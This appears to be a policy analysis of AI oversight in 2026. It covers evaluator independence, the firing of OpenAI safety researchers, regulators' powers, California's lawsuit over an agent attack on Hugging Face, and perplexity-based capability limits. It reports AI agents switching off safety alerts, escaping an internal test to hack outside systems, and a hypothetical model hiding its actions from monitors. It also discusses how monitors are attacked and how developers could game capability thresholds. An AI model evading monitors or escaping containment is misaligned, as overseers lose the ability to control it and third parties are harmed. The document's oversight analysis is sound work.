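Outside evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in connection with an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* in The Straits Times. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

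Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without identifying a specific message or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. All three fired researchers denied being the source of a news report on security concerns about OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive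 information policy* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI normally keeps employment matters private and thought a public exchange would not be productive.

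The public evidence does not show who is right. All three had posted publicly about AI safety in the weeks before OpenAI dismissed them. On September 10, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. OpenAI kept both of them for about three more weeks, which somewhat supports its claim that it tolerates criticism. An employee who gives an evaluator secrets it is not allowed to see may also deserve dismissal, even if his motives are good.

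But OpenAI's explanation leaves other employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). An employee with $3 million in unvested shares who thinks that speaking frankly carries a 1% risk of dismissal would face an expected loss of $30,000, with nothing personal to gain. She might stay silent even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing her colleagues.

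Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, but for a narrower assessment than METR had wanted. The company could have reassured its staff more by letting a neutral outsider read the disputed messages in confidence and report whether they broke a written rule.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would protect | What the developer could still do |
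|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | The evaluator's income | Restrict access or redact the report |
| Random assignment | The choice of evaluator | Give the chosen evaluator poor access |
| Cooling-off period | Evaluators' judgment from the hope of a job | Choose friendly evaluators |
| Protected contact | Conversations between staff and evaluators | Withhold models and documents |
| Whistleblower law | Staff who report serious dangers or violations | Punish conversations that the law does not cover |

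Under a pooled levy, an evaluator's income would no longer come directly from the developer it evaluates. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, supports pooled funding because, before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could look for the agency that would give them the best rating.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. Six developers would together contribute $60 million to $300 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, so a fund that paid for embedded evaluators at every developer would probably need a higher rate. Koivula and Tlaie would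 start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. That would be quick, but developers that controlled the fund could collectively favor lenient assessors, and any of them could stop contributing. A compulsory levy under a board that the developers did not appoint would avoid both problems.

Making developers change evaluators every few years would add little if they still chose the next one. Gujarat's old audit system had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports. Rotation makes more sense when evaluators are assigned at random, because it then limits how close an evaluator can become to a developer without letting the developer pick a more lenient replacement.

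Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators might later work for the developer they assess. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI could bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it. The main drawback is that evaluators would be harder to recruit, because developers pay very well and some people would not want to give up the option of working for one. Barring people who recently left a developer from becoming evaluators would do more damage, because it would exclude many of those who best understand how developers currently train models.

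Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may also still own shares in their old company. When Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on one November morning, an evaluator with $1 million of them would have gained $80,000. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares, or not to evaluate that developer until they can, would deprive the field of much less expertise than banning former employees.

A developer could protect contact between its staff and evaluators by listing in advance the few subjects that employees must not discuss and promising not to punish anyone for discussing the rest. Anthropic's agreement with METR already works much like this, while some of OpenAI's agreements let evaluators talk only to approved staff. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. A promise from the developer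 would not be enough for this, because the developer would be the one deciding whether it had retaliated.

California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a misleading but legal safety test would probably not be protected. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of recipients and bind them to the same duty of confidentiality as employees. Staff could then report a problem before it became a catastrophe or a crime, and the developer could still sue an evaluator who leaked its secrets.

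Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. O'Shaughnessy cautions that organizations that undergo an assessment only to comply with the law tend to do the minimum. A developer's staff could therefore be less open with evaluators than they are in a voluntary project. But an evaluator with a legal right of entry could at least publish a harsh report and still come back the following year.

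## Whether oversight can change what a developer builds

An evaluator with a legal right to enter a company's premises can still only write a report. For that report to change what the company builds, someone has to detect a problem and tell a body that has authority over the company. That body needs a standard for when to act, a deadline for acting, and a sanction that outweighs what the company gains by carrying on.

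American coal mining has all six steps. Methane can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air. Federal rules require mine operators to test for it, shut down electrical equipment in the affected area at 1%, and withdraw nearly everyone at 1.5%. Federal inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year and can order miners out if they see an imminent danger. An operator that ignores them risks fines or prosecution. Because the methane limits are far below the explosive range, a mine has to stop work before the gas can explode.

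In 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Federal investigators found that the operator had recorded some hazards only in an internal book that inspectors did not see, and that staff had warned each other when inspectors arrived. The inspectors had plenty of authority, but they could not act on hazards the company had hidden from them.

If each of the six steps independently works 80% of the time, all six work together only about 26% of the time. If five work perfectly but the remaining one never happens, the finding changes nothing. A government could therefore pay for much better tests without reducing a developer's discretion at all. The UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but OpenAI decided when the model was ready. METR told Anthropic that its February risk report did not support its conclusion about automated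 research, but no rule specified what Anthropic had to do next.

### Who can do what in December 2026

| Body or law | What it sees | Before or after release | Can it stop training, internal use or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents it demands; models and source code during an evaluation | Mostly after, though developers may have to notify it of a very large model earlier | Release in the EU only |
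| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers agree to share | Often before | None of them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Often before | None of them |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, confidential incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Both | None of them; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
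| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Both, from January 1, 2027 | None of them; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| State attorneys general | Records they can subpoena | Usually after harm or deception | Only by persuading a judge |
| Federal Trade Commission | Records it can demand | Usually after harm or deception | Only through a court or a settlement |
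| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's safety processes and reports from its managers | Before | Release; its power over training and internal use is less clear |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Notice of major corporate decisions | Before | Not directly, but it can elect most of the board |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the public bodies in the table. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

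But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to the Act's preamble, the duties also should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the developer's next commercial model might or might not meet those conditions, and the developer would decide first.

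The American and British institutes often see models earlier, but only because developers let them. In June, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress had never formally authorized CAISI, the American institute. Trump's executive order of June 2 invites developers to submit models for federal review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

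In June 2026, an embargo forced Anthropic to remove public access to its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Access ended on June 12 and returned on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the embargo. The Commerce Department then withdrew the export controls completely but reserved the right to reconsider.

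California's SB 53 reaches further inside a company than the EU law. Large developers must publicly explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, but no official can order it to stop. New York's law largely copies SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

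OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to hold back a model before release. California and Delaware made the committee a condition of approving OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and it belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The Delaware attorney general said at the time that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's remit also covers development, but the attorney general mentioned a halt only in connection with release. Its members are not completely independent. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so a long delay could reduce the foundation's wealth.

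Anthropic's trust is further from day-to-day decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board, which can overrule the chief executive. This gives them strong power over a company that behaves badly for years, but it is a slow way to stop a training run. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

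### A model that hides its actions

Suppose that on December 7, 2026, an engineer at a large Californian developer discovers that an unreleased model, which writes research code for its successor, has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors for three weeks. This is plausible because OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had switched off safety alerts.

| When | Who learns of it | What they could do |
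|---|---|---|
| December 7 | The engineer and her managers | Shut the model down, restrict it or carry on |
| Within days, if staff tell them | Directors and any embedded evaluators | Directors could overrule the managers; evaluators could investigate and perhaps publish |
| By December 22, if the developer decides the law covers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Read the report and pass it to other officials |
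| By about March 2027, if the developer decides it doesn't | The same office, perhaps, in a quarterly summary | Very little |
| Months later, if someone leaks it | A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission | Investigate and go to court |
| Possibly never | The EU AI Office, CAISI, the UK institute and the public | Nothing, unless the developer shares the model or releases it |

SB 53 comes close to describing this case. A developer has 15 days to report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. But the duty applies only if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and could say, perhaps correctly, that the model was only hiding shortcuts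 on dull tasks.

The state cannot make the developer stop using the model, even after the developer reports the incident. If the developer wrongly fails to report it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, but only after discovering the failure. In January, New York's law will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it won't let New York order a developer to stop using a model.

Whether and when outsiders learned of the incident would depend heavily on the company. At Anthropic, METR's embedded staff might hear about it from a colleague the same day. At OpenAI, Apollo might find it if OpenAI had selected that model for the assessment. A developer without embedded evaluators does not have to tell anyone outside for 15 days. That is one day longer than the wait Anthropic has proposed between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της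 Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes that wait as still only a plan.

Some of the proposed federal powers would not help much either. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale SB 53 uses, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could order a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

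Involving a judge would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, when officials acted without one. But a model that had hidden its actions for three weeks would probably not meet the standard, because nobody could show that a disaster was imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limitation. Fathom, which supports that bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a disaster is imminent, just as coal miners are protected from methane before it is about to explode.

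Amodei's November outline has a better standard for this case. It would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A model that could defeat its developer's monitors would be an example. In November, Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state AI laws.

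### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The suit tests whether a state can change a developer's conduct with laws written for ordinary businesses. Bonta claims OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

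*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 21 OpenAI took responsibility for its agents' attack and said it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test. This admission may be less damaging than it sounds, because testers often switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do. The dispute is more likely to be about whether OpenAI took enough care to contain the agents.

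The remaining claims are allegations that no court has tested, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant supervision. His office opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena. It alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and did not answer detailed questions about 80 losses of control that the office says the company has admitted.

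OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. This reply may persuade a judge that OpenAI acted in good faith, but following common practice is not always a defense. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios then.

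Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson at only $1,250 per violation, because there were so many misleading communications.

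The order would matter much more than the money, since it could change how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models. But Bonta may have trouble showing that a danger to the public counts as a nuisance when the known victims are mostly organizations whose computers were attacked. The case may also take a long time. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the last three companies settled the resulting nuisance case for $305 million in 2019. A judge could issue a temporary order much sooner, though Bonta would have to show that he was likely to win.

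Even a fast lawsuit can come after a model's release has begun, as when Bonta sued 74 days after OpenAI started rolling out Astra. The case could still help the next investigation, because a judge can compel OpenAI to produce records that an evaluator could only request. Other developers may also tighten their tests to avoid a similar suit.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes a joint demand for information about the Hugging Face attack. It refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released", although the agents had escaped from an internal test. The distinction matters because most laws start to apply when a model is released, and state lawyers will need technical help to make it correctly.

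### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's proposal to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity would help set a standard for when to act. On November 22, eight days before the company's statement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his measurements in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI much better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures as logarithms of perplexity, so lower values still mean better prediction. The middle column converts them to perplexity, assuming they are natural logarithms.

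| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that Pachocki cannot yet identify |

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt.

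Developers can measure perplexity throughout training and often predict it beforehand, which is a big advantage over most safety tests. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect before a dangerous model was complete, while developers usually can't test hacking ability until they have a model to test.

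OpenAI has not said who would take the measurements. Its own figures come from private code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An independent body could solve this by writing a secret test text and running it on each developer's machines. That would be cheap and far less intrusive than reading the companies' messages.

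Differences between models are small enough that technical choices can hide them. Suppose a model's predictions of a 1,000-character text have a total error of 190, the sum of the error on each fragment. If the model splits the text into 280 fragments, the average error is 0.68. If it uses longer fragments and needs only 250, the average is 0.76. The model predicts the whole text just as well, but its score looks like that of an earlier generation. Dividing by the number of characters would prevent this particular trick, since the error per character is 0.19 either way.

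Other tricks are harder to prevent. A developer that wants to stay below a capability limit has a reason to make its model look worse at prediction. It could leave out training data that resembles the test, so that a model with alarming knowledge of biology would score badly on a test made of code. It could also stop pretraining just before the limit and improve the model by other means. Pachocki acknowledges that longer reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Running many copies together has the same effect. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had no better perplexity as a group than one agent alone.

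Judging the safeguards is harder still. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model, and accepts that applying the standards will "require some degree of judgment". But Pachocki's essay does not specify the milestone developers would have to reach or who would confirm it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If each developer decides for itself, one that is falling behind a competitor will be tempted to judge its own monitoring good enough.

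An outside team could make the test more objective by attacking the monitors, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. If the rule required monitors to catch 99% of hidden actions, agents that together attempted 1,000 a day would still complete about ten undetected, so the right percentage would depend on what those ten could do. Someone also has to set that percentage, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open what role governments would have. Amodei's outline provides the public authority that OpenAI's proposal lacks, and the two would work better together than either alone.

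### Compulsory tests without a power to block

A government can require tests without giving the evaluator the power to stop anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board has roughly this role after accidents. It investigates them and publishes recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine a railroad. The Transportation Department must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days. The board says that regulators, companies and others have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

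The board's other recommendations can take a long time to be adopted. Around 1970, it began recommending systems that automatically stop a train if the driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them on the required lines only in 2020. The systems were expensive, and no one had the power to make railroads pay for them until Congress acted.

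The same difference would probably appear in AI. Suppose fixing a flaw would take two months and the delay would cost the developer $2 billion. If a bad published report would cost it $500 million in sales, it will release the model unfixed. If the report would cost it $3 billion, it will fix the flaw first. Publication therefore works best when repairs are cheap and customers can switch to a competitor. It works badly for a model used only for internal research, because the developer has no sales of that model to lose.

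OpenAI's current arrangements are even weaker because they are voluntary, and none of the terms ITPro reports gives the evaluators a say in whether training continues.

Giving evaluators a permanent veto would create other problems. An organization with a few dozen staff would decide what a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could sell, and the company and its competitors would put enormous pressure on it. Developers might also be less candid with it. A temporary hold seems more sensible. An evaluator that found a serious problem could pause a release or an internal use for, say, 14 days, and a public body would then have to extend or end the pause. The evaluator would decide whether the evidence was serious, and the public body would decide how much risk to accept. The public body would need enough experts to decide within two weeks, and few governments have them now.

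### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's main delaying tactic, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On those figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

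The previous Congress moved slowly on AI legislation. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills from a broader AI package had reached a floor vote by mid-September.

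Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many of the bills that lawmakers may now pursue. Several would supply a step that is currently missing:

| Proposal | What it would add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More money and legal authority for CAISI | Better detection | Developers could still refuse to share a model |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Prompt reports of loss of control and unsafe self-improvement | Reports alone stop nothing |
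| AI Kill Switch Act | An official who could order a shutdown | It would apply only once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents |
| CLAIM Act and AI Agent Accountability Act | Lawsuits over hacking by AI agents | Victims would have to know who attacked them |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Audits of AI that helps to build its successors, more incident reports, and room for stricter state laws | Its Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes |

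Trump would probably block the strongest measures, such as a ban on superintelligence or a compulsory license, with a veto. He has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", and either measure would directly reject his policy. He might accept a law closer to the White House Accord, since he has already signed a text that anticipates later legislation. Such a law could require outside audits and stronger internal controls without giving anyone the power to block a model.

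Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours who wants much stricter rules, thinks that whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and kill switches might attract enough Republican votes to override a veto. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties are already trying to add chip export controls to the latest defense bill.

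Congress can also demand information without the president's consent. Committees can question executives under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and which safety tests they chose not to publish. If a company refuses, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena. Hearings could immediately provide much of the information missing from current reporting, though they cannot stop a training run. Wiblin considers them one of the most useful things Congress can do without a new law.

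Congress could override a veto and still not control how the president used the law. If the law allowed the Commerce Secretary to halt a dangerous model, Trump could dismiss the secretary. Legislators who expect him not to use such a power have good reason to include provisions that work without him, such as fixed reporting deadlines and a right for victims to sue. The reworked FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws would help for the same reason, because California or New York could then pass a law letting a state official decide whether to halt a model.
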